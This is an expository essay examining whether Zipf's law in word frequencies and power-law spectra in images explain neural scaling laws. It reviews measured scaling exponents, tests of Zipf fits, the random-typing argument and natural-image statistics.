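# Zipf's law in language and images as an explanation of neural scaling laws

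## Scaling laws, heavy tails and the argument that joins them

A neural scaling law is an empirical relation between a trained neural network's error and the resources used to train it, which are the number of adjustable weights (parameters), the amount of training data, and the amount of computation. Over wide ranges, the error falls roughly as a power law in each resource, so multiplying a resource by ten reduces the error by about the same factor whatever the starting point.

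Language also follows power laws, which people noticed long before anyone trained a neural network. The best known is Zipf's law. The second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on through a very long list of rarer words.

Many researchers suspect that neural scaling laws arise from power laws in the data. On this account, a network learns common patterns first and rarer ones as it grows, and its error falls as a power law because the frequency of the patterns does too. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, call this a "popular suggestion" but dispute that this explanation is needed.

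### What the loss measures

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over a large body of text, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

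*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 3 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in twenty. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

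No model can get to zero on real text, because real text is not fully predictable. After "she put the book on the", a shelf, a table and a floor are all reasonable, and even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. The loss of that perfect predictor is the irreducible loss, E. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, identify it with the entropy of natural text. They split the rest of the loss into a part due to the network's limited size and a part due to its limited training data. If each part falls as a power law, the whole is

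L = E + A·N^-α_N + B·D^-α_D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. When data are plentiful the last term drops out and the law is L = E + A·N^-α_N. When the network is very large, the same form holds for data, L = E + B·D^-α_D.

A theory of scaling laws has to explain the exponents. With α_N = 0.34, ten times the parameters cut the size-dependent part of the loss to 46% of its previous value, and halving that part takes a little under eight times the parameters. On logarithmic axes, a plot of the loss minus E against parameter count should be a straight line with slope -α_N. This relationship holds only over "large but finite regimes", according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text that treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

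### The exponents people have measured

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Their formula had no constant term E, so the loss it predicts approaches zero. They knew that the loss must eventually level off because language has entropy, but they saw no sign of this in their runs.

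Those exponents are now mostly of historical interest. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the law with a floor, E. They got exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a floor of 1.69 nats. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of those runs from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, with a floor of 1.82 nats. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to two newer sets of runs and got exponents of 0.34 and 0.31 on one, and 0.27 and 0.24 on the other.

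The later exponents are roughly three to four times the 2020 ones, in part because the 2020 fits left out the floor, which makes a fitted exponent too small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes the difference to the small size of the 2020 models and to Kaplan's team not counting the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors.

Even the newer figures are not reliable to the second decimal. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) re-examined four published sets of training runs and found many alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the curve from a standard fitting procedure. When extrapolated well beyond the data, these curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the computation they implied for the same target loss. Estimates of the loss floor, E, are also uncertain. When Videau and colleagues added a single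 parameter to let model size and data interact, the fitted E on their own runs dropped from 1.75 to 1.14. The measured exponents available for testing a theory are therefore rather imprecise.

### Ranks and heavy tails

To draw a rank-frequency plot, count how often each item occurs, sort the items from most to least common, and plot frequency against rank with both axes logarithmic. If the points lie on a straight line, frequency is a power law in rank:

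frequency ∝ k^-(1+α)

Here k is the rank and α is the tail exponent. Zipf's original law is the case α = 0, where frequency is proportional to 1/k.

The exponent is written as 1+α so that α alone describes how quickly the tail shrinks. For α above zero, the items beyond rank n together make up a share of all occurrences that falls approximately as n^-α. When α is small, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that this share shrinks slowly and rare items together still make up a large part of the total even far down the list.

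If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed Zipf's law exactly, the ten most common words would make up about 26% of running text, and the words beyond the thousandth would still make up about 34%. With α = 1, where frequency falls with the square of rank, the words beyond the thousandth would make up only about 0.06%. If frequency instead decayed exponentially, with each word half as common as the one before it, all the words beyond the twentieth would together account for about one occurrence in a million, leaving a bigger model almost nothing more to learn.

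### Three different power laws

The data contain at least three power laws, each describing something different, although people discussing scaling often refer to "the power law in the data" as if there were only one.

Zipf's law describes how often items occur. A rare item may still matter a great deal to the prediction when it does occur.

The covariance spectrum describes how variation is distributed across directions. If a photograph is treated as a long list of pixel brightnesses, a direction is a pattern of pixels that change together, such as the whole frame growing lighter, or the left half lightening while the right half darkens. In natural photographs, the variance along each direction falls off roughly as a power law when the directions are ranked from most variance to least. A direction far down this ranking can be present very faintly in almost every image, so it need not be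 rare in the way an unusual word is.

Words in a text constrain each other much less when they are hundreds of places apart than when they are close together. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token given the preceding text, approaches its limit as more of that text becomes available. The correlation and the entropy's excess over its limit both decay approximately as power laws.

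Shuffling all the words in a book would leave every word count the same, so Zipf's law would still hold, but the correlations between neighbouring words and across paragraphs would disappear. Evidence for a power law in word frequency is therefore not evidence for a power law in how correlations decay with distance, or vice versa.

### The argument in premises

The popular suggestion, spelled out, runs as follows.

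1. Text and images contain a very large number of separate things to learn, such as words, facts, grammatical constructions and kinds of object.
2. The frequencies of these items follow a power law in rank.
3. A network learns the common items before the rare ones.
4. A larger network, or one with more data or computation, reaches further down the list.
5. Therefore the loss falls as a power law in scale, and what further scale adds is rarer structure.

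Suppose a network has learned the first n items, and each item it hasn't learned adds the same amount to the loss whenever it occurs. The loss above the floor is then proportional to the share of occurrences that come from items beyond rank n, which falls as n^-α. If n also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss above the floor falls with the same exponent as the number of parameters grows, so α_N = α.

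This argument is neat, but it assumes more than it seems to. Its first premise concerns the frequencies of "items", which researchers who take them to be discrete call quanta. Nobody has a list of these items or has directly observed them, so word counts stand in for their frequencies. Exact Zipf frequencies (α = 0) would not produce a power law, because the unlearned share would fall linearly with the logarithm of n. The premise about learning order is a claim about training that experiments can check. Either half of the conclusion could also hold without the other. The loss might follow a power law for reasons unrelated to rare items, and a network might keep acquiring rare facts while its loss followed some other curve.

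### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the argument's best-known informal statement in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023). Asked why scaling works, he answered that "we still don't have a satisfying explanation for it", then offered one that he described as hand-waving. Drawing on ideas from physics about long tails of correlations, he suggested that a language model first learns the most common patterns, such as the parts of speech and the order they come in, and then more and more subtle correlations. It made sense to him that each added order of magnitude should capture more of the distribution, but he could not explain why the improvement is so smooth with both parameters and data. He also mentioned a rival idea from his colleague Jared Kaplan,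 which relies on the fractal dimension of the data.

In the same interview, Amodei said that the loss is predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, but that particular abilities such as arithmetic or coding are very hard to predict. He compared this to weather forecasting, where averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Although a heavy tail can help explain why scaling works, he also used rarity to describe how it might fail. If progress stopped, he would suspect that the tokens that matter most for a skill like high-level programming are so rare that other tokens dominate the loss. He did not expect this to happen.

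A year later Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), asked much the same question and got a fuller answer. Amodei, who trained as a physicist, compared patterns in language to 1/f noise, a kind of fluctuation whose power at each frequency f is proportional to 1/f, so that slower fluctuations are larger and no single scale stands out. He suggested that natural processes with many different scales tend towards distributions of this shape, much as sums of many similar effects tend towards a bell curve. (His example, the thermal noise in a resistor, is a poor one because that noise is nearly flat across frequencies, and the 1/f component appears when a current flows.) He said that patterns in language run from very common words, through basic noun-verb structure, noun-verb agreement and sentence structure, to the themes of paragraphs, and that "If you have a small network, you only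 get the common stuff." He argued that if the long tail of further patterns is smooth, performance should improve smoothly as networks grow, but he called his guess about the tail "pure speculation".

The analogy is suggestive, but it conflates the power laws distinguished above. The "frequency" in 1/f noise is cycles per second, not how often an item occurs, so the physics is closer to a power-law spectrum than to Zipf's law. The ladder of patterns has a similar problem, since agreement between nouns and verbs shows up far more often in English than most individual words do, and nearly every paragraph has a theme. If models learn these things late, it is probably because the patterns are subtle or depend on words that are far apart, rather than because they are rare.

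Published research supports Amodei's admission. Kaplan and colleagues had already written in 2020 that they lacked a solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". In October 2025, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still described the reason for the power-law fall in cross-entropy as unclear.

### Four views

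Researchers have taken four positions on whether Zipf's law explains neural scaling laws. On the frequency view, which keeps the argument's premises largely intact, scaling lets a network learn rarer items. On the spectrum view, scaling lets it learn progressively weaker directions of variation instead. On the context view, more data lets a model use more distant words, and the loss falls at a rate set by how correlations and conditional entropy decay. The fourth view is that scaling laws don't require power-law data, since Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law loss curves in small networks trained on random walks over a graph with no power law in it.

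## How well word frequencies follow Zipf's law

The claim that learnable items have power-law frequencies rests mostly on word counts, which people have been making for more than a century. According to *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion*, Jean-Baptiste Estoup, general secretary of the French institute of stenography, was perhaps the first to notice the regularity. The law is named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in 1932. Zipf acknowledged that Estoup had noticed it first.

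The three most common words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, are "the" (69,971 occurrences), "of" (36,411) and "and" (28,852). Starting from the count for "the", Zipf's law predicts 34,986 occurrences of "of" and 23,324 of "and", so "of" is 4% more common than predicted and "and" is 24% more common.

In 1953 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed a correction, which adds a constant q to the rank:

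frequency ∝ (k + q)^-(1+α)

Piantadosi's (2014) critical review, *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, gives q as about 2.7, with the exponent on rank, 1+α, still close to 1. The constant q flattens the top of the curve, where the plain law tends to fall too steeply, but it lowers the relative frequency by less than 3% at rank 100 and by about 0.03% at rank 10,000. The Zipf-Mandelbrot law therefore describes common words better but leaves the tail, which the scaling argument relies on, almost unchanged.

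### How much text the tail holds

Suppose again that a language has 50,000 words with frequencies exactly proportional to 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.4, so the word at rank k makes up 1/(11.4 k) of all text. The most common word accounts for 8.8% of the text, the top 100 words for about 46%, the top 1,000 for about 66% and the top 10,000 for about 86%. Each time the list of top words gets ten times longer, it covers about 20 percentage points more of the text.

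The other 40,000 words make up the remaining 14%. Each is very rare, and the last word on the list appears about once in 570,000 words. A reader who knew only the top 10,000 words would meet an unknown word about once every seven words.

Real English is about as lopsided. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* reports that 0.3% of distinct words make up half of all text. In the imaginary language, about 170 words make up half, which is also about 0.3% of the list. The agreement is partly luck, since the number of distinct words keeps growing with the size of the collection of text.

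### Tests of the fit

Almost anything that falls steadily looks fairly straight on logarithmic axes. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) set out a stricter procedure that has become standard. They use maximum likelihood to estimate the exponent, and also estimate the point above which the power law is supposed to hold. They then simulate data from the fitted law to see how often chance alone would produce a fit as bad as the real one, and reject the law if this happens 10% of the time or less. Finally, they compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

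They applied this to 24 datasets that people had described as following power laws, from earthquakes to surnames. Seven failed outright, and the only case they called "truly convincing" was the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

The power law fitted to *Moby Dick*, the best in the collection, covers only words that occur about seven times or more, which is roughly 3,000 of the book's 18,855 distinct words. The other 16,000 or so are rare words and lie outside the fit, but the scaling argument needs a power law among rare words. The comparison with a log-normal distribution was also inconclusive (p = 0.69).

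Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, used a stricter test that required the law to hold for every word, including those that occur only once. They tested 31,075 English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, against three versions of the law that agree for common words but differ for rare ones. A power law in the observed relation between rank and frequency passed in about 40% of the books. A power law in the number of words that share a given frequency passed in about 15%.

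Almost no books fitted the remaining version, which Mandelbrot had derived by assuming that words are drawn independently, each with a fixed probability, and that these probabilities follow a power law in rank. This version is closest to what simple theories of scaling assume about their items. The poor fit may be due more to the assumption of independence than to the power law, since an author who has just mentioned a whale is likely to mention it again.

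Piantadosi found a flaw in the standard plot. Researchers usually take a word's rank and its frequency from the same text, so a word that happens to be overcounted gets both a higher frequency and a better rank. Even if all words were equally common, the plot would slope downwards. To avoid this, Piantadosi split the occurrences of each word at random into two halves, and took the rank from one half and the frequency from the other.

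On the American National Corpus, a collection of written American English, the Zipf-Mandelbrot law accounted for nearly all the variation in word frequency. But its errors rose and fell in a pattern, even among the 25 most common words, and they were also systematic for rare words. Piantadosi concludes that word frequencies are only "near-Zipfian", and that none of the simple formulas is the true one, so it is pointless to argue over which is.

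### The bend at high ranks

An exact 1/k law can't continue forever, because its frequencies would eventually add up to more than 100%. If "the" makes up 7% of English, the total passes 100% at around the millionth word. In practice the curve bends much earlier.

Gerlach and Altmann (2012), in *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages*, compared seven heavy-tailed formulas with word counts from Google Books, which cover several million books and more than 100 billion words. None fitted exactly, as expected with so much data, but the best for English was a pair of power laws joined at a break. The frequency of the word at rank k falls as 1/k up to rank 7,873 and as k^-1.77 beyond that. They fitted the same formula to four other languages.

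| Language | Rank at the break | Exponent on rank beyond it | Tail exponent α beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,873 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| French | 8,208 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 8,757 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| German | 19,863 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 62,238 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The double law was the second-best description for German and Russian. Gerlach and Altmann think the later breaks occur because both languages have many inflected forms, each of which they counted as a separate word.

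Other studies have found the same bend. In *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics*, Bellina and Servedio (2025) estimated an exponent of about 2 past rank 8,000 for most of the languages they studied, and about 1.5 for German. In *Zipf's law in 50 languages*, Yu, Xu and Liu (2018) found a downward bend in all 50. Chinese is a more basic exception, since the law may fail for single characters but hold for combinations of them (*Complex systems approach to natural language*, 2024).

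The bend matters for scaling because the share of text still to be learned doesn't fall as a power law when word frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly. Beyond the bend, that share does fall as a power law, but it is much smaller. In Gerlach and Altmann's fit for English, words beyond rank 10,000 make up about 10% of text, those beyond rank 50,000 about 3%, and those beyond rank 1,000,000 about 0.3%. If the items networks learn were just words, large models would have little left to gain from learning more of them.

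Researchers disagree about what causes the bend. Bellina and Servedio attribute it to the limits of human memory. People can use only a limited number of words efficiently, so they express rarer ideas by combining words they already have. German writers can join words into a single compound, which would explain the gentler bend in German.

Williams, Bagrow and colleagues (2014), in *Text mixing shapes the anatomy of rank-frequency distributions*, think instead that the break comes from pooling texts. A second book repeats many of the words in the first, so it adds fewer new words to the pooled list than it would to its own, and the pooled curve steepens. If so, the break should come near the average number of distinct words per book. For nearly 20,000 English books, the average was 5,899 and the break was at 5,849. German and Dutch also matched well, but in French the break came at 17,715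 against an average of 8,301, and Portuguese was off by a similar factor. *Relating Zipf's law to textual information* (2018) supports the pooling account to the extent that the second regime appears only in large mixtures of texts.

Which explanation is right may not matter for neural scaling. Language models are trained on an enormous mixture of texts, which should show the bend under either one.

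### Phrases and tokens

Sequences of words have different frequency distributions from single words. Bellina and Servedio found that the exponent for pairs of adjacent words stays close to 1 over several orders of magnitude. When they pooled all sequences of one to five words, the curve followed Zipf's law without a bend. *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words* reports that when about 4,000 works of literature were cut into phrases at random places, the phrases typically gave exponents of 1 or less, while single words gave exponents above 1. Piantadosi notes that older studies disagreed about whether word sequences follow the law.

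The tail's share of occurrences depends heavily on the unit counted. If a billion distinct phrases had frequencies exactly proportional to 1/k, those beyond the millionth would make up 32% of all occurrences, compared with about 0.3% for English words on the fit above. A language model learns more than single words, so phrases might represent its "items" better than words do. But nobody has shown that they do, and without knowing the right unit, we can't infer the items' tail exponent from word counts.

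Language models process text as tokens rather than words, and most use tokens produced by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while a word like "catamaran" may remain in several pieces. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) points out that the pieces need not correspond to words or to meaningful parts of words.

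Splitting words into tokens ends the frequency curve at the vocabulary size, which was 50,257 for the models of Kaplan and colleagues, whereas Gerlach and Altmann's English data contained more than four million distinct words. The far tail disappears because the pieces of a rare word also occur in other words and are therefore more common than the word itself. Rare words still appear in the text as rare sequences of tokens, but a count of single tokens doesn't show them.

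Engineers choose the vocabulary size, which partly determines the shape of the token frequency curve. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) treats a close fit to Zipf's law as a guide to choosing that size. Even if the guide works, that would not show that the tail is the reason scaling works, because a better way of splitting text into tokens could help a model for other reasons. Measurement is also a problem, because *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* estimates the exponent by fitting a least-squares line to the log-log plot, the method that Clauset and colleagues warned against.

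### Why the curve arises

Zipf's law has many proposed explanations. One of the oldest is preferential reuse, which the economist Herbert Simon modeled in 1955. At each step in his model, the writer either introduces a new word, with a small fixed probability, or repeats an earlier one, with a probability proportional to how often it has already occurred. Common words therefore become more common, and word frequency falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of 1 minus the probability of a new word.

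Simon's model gives a straight line with no bend. Gerlach and Altmann reproduced the bend by adding a finite core vocabulary and making new words outside it less likely as more of them come into use. Piantadosi raises the more basic objection that words recur in a text probably because the writer is still on the same topic, and the model has no topics.

Zipf himself preferred an explanation based on effort. Speakers would like a small vocabulary that they can use for everything, while hearers would like a different word for every meaning, and Zipf thought the law was the compromise. Mandelbrot gave the idea of efficiency a mathematical form:

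1. With an alphabet of K letters there are K^l possible words of length l. If the most common words get the shortest strings, the length of the word at rank k grows as the logarithm of k.
2. A code that conveys as much information as possible for a given average length makes the probability of a word fall exponentially with its length.
3. An exponential function of a logarithm is a power, so frequency is a power of rank.

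Piantadosi describes a later version of the efficiency account, a 2003 model by Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and Ricard Solé in which a single parameter sets the balance between the speaker's effort and the hearer's. The model gives Zipf's law when the parameter is 0.41 but not when it is 0.3 or 0.5, and it is hard to see why every language would have a value of 0.41.

The straight line may also come from mixing different kinds of word. A language has a few common conjunctions and many nouns, most of them rare. According to *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, most parts of speech don't follow the law separately, and it appears only when they are pooled. However, Piantadosi, who let the exponent and the shift vary, found that many parts of speech fit fairly well. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, simulated a language in which word classes differ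 in size and word meanings differ in how specific they are. Neither difference was enough to produce the law by itself.

### Random typing

The psychologist George Miller offered a much more deflating explanation in 1957. Imagine a monkey at a typewriter with K letter keys and a space bar. It hits the space bar with probability s and otherwise hits a letter at random, and a "word" is whatever comes between two spaces. A particular word of length l then has a probability proportional to ((1-s)/K)^l. There are K^l words of that length, so its rank is roughly K^l. Putting the two together gives

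frequency ∝ k^-(1+α), with α = -ln(1-s)/ln K

If the monkey has 26 letters to choose from and types a space 18% of the time, α is about 0.06, so its text follows Zipf's law almost exactly. *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent* (2015) explains that the curve has steps if all the letters are equally likely, because words of the same length are then equally frequent.

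Piantadosi splits real text at the letter "e" instead of at spaces, so "I ate a enchilada for easter" yields fragments such as "nchilada for". The 25,000 most common fragments in the American National Corpus still follow a near-Zipfian curve.

Suppose someone trains a language model on the monkey's text, one character at a time. The text has a heavy tail of increasingly rare words, but the best possible predictor needs only the probabilities of the 27 keys, because earlier characters don't help predict the next one. The irreducible loss is about 3.1 nats per character, and a tiny network could reach it after training on enough text to estimate 27 frequencies. A network a thousand times larger would do no better, even though most of the possible words would be missing from both networks' training data.

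If the model read each word as a single token, it would have to estimate the frequency of every word separately, including those in the tail, but it would have nothing else to learn about a rare word. So a Zipf curve by itself is not evidence that rare items carry structure that a larger network could find. That depends on whether rare words help to predict other words and vice versa, and rank-frequency plots don't show either.

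### Replies to the random-typing argument

Several researchers have replied that real language differs from random typing. In *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) compared real and random texts with three statistical tests and found that their rank distributions differed, even when they set the typing probabilities to match the real text. Yu and colleagues found that random typing doesn't produce the downward bend they saw in all 50 languages.

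The psychologist Davis Howes objected in 1968 that Miller's argument ranks words strictly by length, as *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* recounts. When all letters are equally likely, every one-letter word is more common than any longer word, but the three most common words in the Brown Corpus of English are "the", "of" and "and". Howes also argued that showing how monkeys would produce the law doesn't show that people produce it for the same reason, since people know whole words and choose them for their meaning.

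Piantadosi gives evidence that meaning affects how often words are used. For a list of basic words in 17 languages, a word's meaning predicted about half of the variation in its log frequency. In English, Russian and Italian, the frequency of a number word is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the number, so "two" is about four times as common as "four", a pattern that random typing would not explain.

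Piantadosi also ran an experiment that is harder to interpret. He asked 25 people to write a story of at least 2,000 words about eight creatures with invented names, such as Wug and Plit, that emerge from a crashed spaceship. The average frequencies of the names were near-Zipfian, even though the names had no history of use and nothing in the instructions favoured one creature over another. This counts against random typing as an explanation, since the participants did not make up the names letter by letter. But it also shows that few conditions are needed to produce a near-Zipfian distribution.

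Another reply is that random typing is compatible with the efficiency accounts because it produces an efficient code by accident. According to *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019), random typing is itself an optimal code, and according to *Re-inventing Willis*, Miller's model and Mandelbrot's are mathematically identical. The derivations above support this, since in both, probability falls exponentially with length and length grows with the logarithm of rank.

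These replies are good evidence that people don't produce language the way the monkey does. But the curve still isn't evidence of learnable structure, because the monkey's text has nearly the same curve and no such structure. Better evidence that there is something to learn from rare words is that people choose them for their meaning, so their frequencies depend on the text's topic.

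## The two power laws found in images

Images have no words to count, so extending the argument from text to images requires something else that follows a power law. Researchers have found two candidates. The first is in the pixels, where broad patterns of light and dark vary much more from image to image than fine ones do. The second is in the objects shown, where a few kinds, such as trees and buildings, appear often and most kinds are rare. People describe both as heavy tails, but neither implies the other.

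### Power and spatial frequency

Any greyscale picture is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of light-dark cycles per degree of the viewer's field of vision, and its power is its squared strength averaged over many pictures. A tree trunk against the sky contributes power mostly at low frequencies, while leaves and gravel add power at high ones.

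In 1987 David Field, and separately G. J. Burton and I. R. Moorhead, published measurements suggesting that the power in natural scenes falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. In the 1990s Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, made a more precise measurement with 70 photographs of a New Jersey wood in springtime. They stood at random points along a path and turned the camera until no nearby objects were in the frame. They found

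power ∝ 1/f^(2-η), with η = 0.19 ± 0.01

where f is spatial frequency. The relation held over about two and a half orders of magnitude in frequency.

If power fell exactly as the inverse square of frequency, no scale would be special. Doubling the frequency would quarter the power of each pattern, but the next band up would have four times as many patterns, so every band spanning a doubling of frequency would contain the same total power. With η = 0.19, each band has about 14% more power than the one below it.

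The exponent seems to depend on more than brightness and shading. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes a test that Ruderman published in 1997. He made each pixel white if it was brighter than average and black if it wasn't. This removed all the greys, but η only moved from 0.19 to 0.20.

The exponent depends on the pictures. In *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations*, Koroteev and Aistov (2022) found that power fell as about f^-2 in some 4,000 photographs of natural scenes. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of -2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of a single photograph. But in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, Randono (2025) found a steeper fall, about f^-3, in STL10, a collection of small pictures of animals, vehicles and other subjects. In *Scene dependence of the non-gaussian scaling properties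 of natural images*, Nevado, Turiel and Parga (2001) studied how contrast changes between scales and also found that exponents differ between visual environments.

### Overlapping objects

Ruderman's explanation for the power law is that pictures consist of objects that partly hide one another. He imagined someone walking over an infinite plane and dropping cardboard cut-outs at random places, each painted a random grey. In this model:

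1. Two points on the same cut-out have the same grey, and two points on different cut-outs have unrelated greys. The correlation between points a distance x apart is therefore proportional to the probability that they lie on the same cut-out.
2. That probability depends on how large the cut-outs are compared with x. If their sizes follow a power law, the probability falls as a power of x.
3. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation, so it follows a power law too.

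Koroteev and Aistov simulated a version of this with square patches. When the number of patches of width N was proportional to N^-3, the power fell as about f^-2, as in their photographs. With an exponent of 3, each doubling of width makes patches a quarter as numerous but gives each four times the area, so small and large patches cover the same total area.

When all the patches had the same width, the spectrum still followed a power law at high frequencies, with an exponent of about -3, because sharp edges are enough to produce one. So a straight line on logarithmic axes is not by itself evidence that object sizes follow a power law. An exponent near -2 is better evidence, but the steep spectrum of STL10 might be explained without a power law in object sizes.

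The power law in this explanation describes how large objects appear, not how common each kind of object is. An object's apparent size depends on its real size and its distance from the camera. Koroteev and Aistov's simulated pictures contain only squares, and Ruderman and Bialek's photographs contained mainly trees, rocks, hillside and a stream.

### From spatial frequency to rank

Theories of learning usually use the covariance spectrum, which ranks directions of variation by their variance, rather than the power at each spatial frequency. One can be converted to the other if the striped patterns are themselves these directions, meaning that the strengths of different patterns are uncorrelated. This should be roughly true when image statistics are the same everywhere in the frame. Randono checked this on STL10 and found almost no correlation between different patterns, except for horizontal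 and vertical ones, which the edges of the frame distort.

The conversion takes three steps.

1. In a square picture L degrees wide, the frequencies that fit lie on a grid with spacing 1/L. The number of patterns with frequency below f is the number of grid points inside a circle of radius f, about πL²f². A picture 15 degrees wide has about 700 patterns below one cycle per degree and about 2,800 below two.
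2. Since power falls with frequency, ranking patterns by variance is the same as ranking them from coarse to fine. The pattern at frequency f therefore has rank i ≈ πL²f², so f is proportional to the square root of i.
3. If power falls as f^-p, the variance at rank i falls as i^-(p/2).

With p = 2, the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i. This has the same form as Zipf's law, with variance in place of frequency of occurrence, but the resemblance arises because images are two-dimensional. In a one-dimensional signal, the same f^-2 spectrum would give 1/i², because the number of patterns below frequency f would grow in proportion to f rather than f².

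### Measured spectra of image datasets

In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) computed the covariance spectrum directly from the pixels of five standard datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, two sets of small photographs of everyday things, and faces. Each spectrum had about ten large variances at the top, then a long stretch falling as i^-(1+α), with 0 < α ≤ 1/2, and then an abrupt cutoff. As they added more random noise to the clothing pictures, α fell from about 1/4 to -1, where the spectrum is flat and the variance is the same in every direction.

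For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports an exponent of -1.35. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) cites values between -1.0 and -1.2 for natural images in general. The conversion above lets readers compare these exponents with the power spectra.

| Images | Fall in power with frequency | Fall in variance with rank |
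|---|---|---|
| Woodland (Ruderman and Bialek) | f^-1.81 | i^-0.9 (converted) |
| Natural scenes (Koroteev and Aistov) | f^-2 | i^-1 (converted) |
| STL10 (Randono) | f^-3 | i^-1.5 (converted) |
| CIFAR-10 (*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*) | f^-2.7 (converted) | i^-1.35 |
| Five collections (Levi and Oz) | f^-2 to f^-3 (converted) | i^-1 to i^-1.5 |

The two kinds of measurement agree fairly well, although the woodland photographs fall just outside Levi and Oz's range. The conversion gives α = -η/2, so η = 0.19 corresponds to an α of about -0.1, although Batterman and Woodward treat α as the counterpart of η.

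Differences of this size change how much of the variance lies in the later directions. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 directions. The directions beyond the hundredth hold about 31% of the total variance if the variances fall as 1/i, compared with about 5% if they fall as i^-1.5.

The fits also cover short ranges. The CIFAR-10 exponent comes from ranks 11 to 200, little more than one order of magnitude, and *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* warns that slopes change with the range chosen. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) fits ranks 8 to 48 out of 192 for patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and compares the power law with an exponential and with a power law with a break. The image fits need such comparisons for the same reason that word counts do.

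### Noise with the same spectrum

Random noise can have the same spectrum as photographs. Randono started with independent random pixels, weakened the finer patterns until power fell as f^-3, and converted the result back into a picture. The resulting pictures look like clouds and contain no objects. Levi and Oz reproduced the main part of their spectra with artificial Gaussian data that had suitable correlations.

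This noise is the visual counterpart of the random typist's text, except that a pixel's neighbours help to predict it. A power-law spectrum is therefore itself a structure that a network could learn. Its coarse patterns are easy to detect, and finer ones are progressively fainter.

But it is only a small part of what photographs contain. Ruderman and Bialek averaged the contrast over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and even with blocks of 32 by 32, extreme values were far more common than in a bell curve. Noise of Randono's kind would follow the bell curve. Batterman and Woodward argue that correlations between pairs of pixels can help show whether two pixels belong to the same object. Telling whether that object is a dog or a cat, they argue, takes correlations among larger groups of pixels.

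A model that matches the spectrum can appear to have learned more about the data than it has. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) measured how well image-generating models had recovered the main directions in photographs of faces. The score was already high with few training images, because the models had matched the power-law decay rather than the underlying structure of the data.

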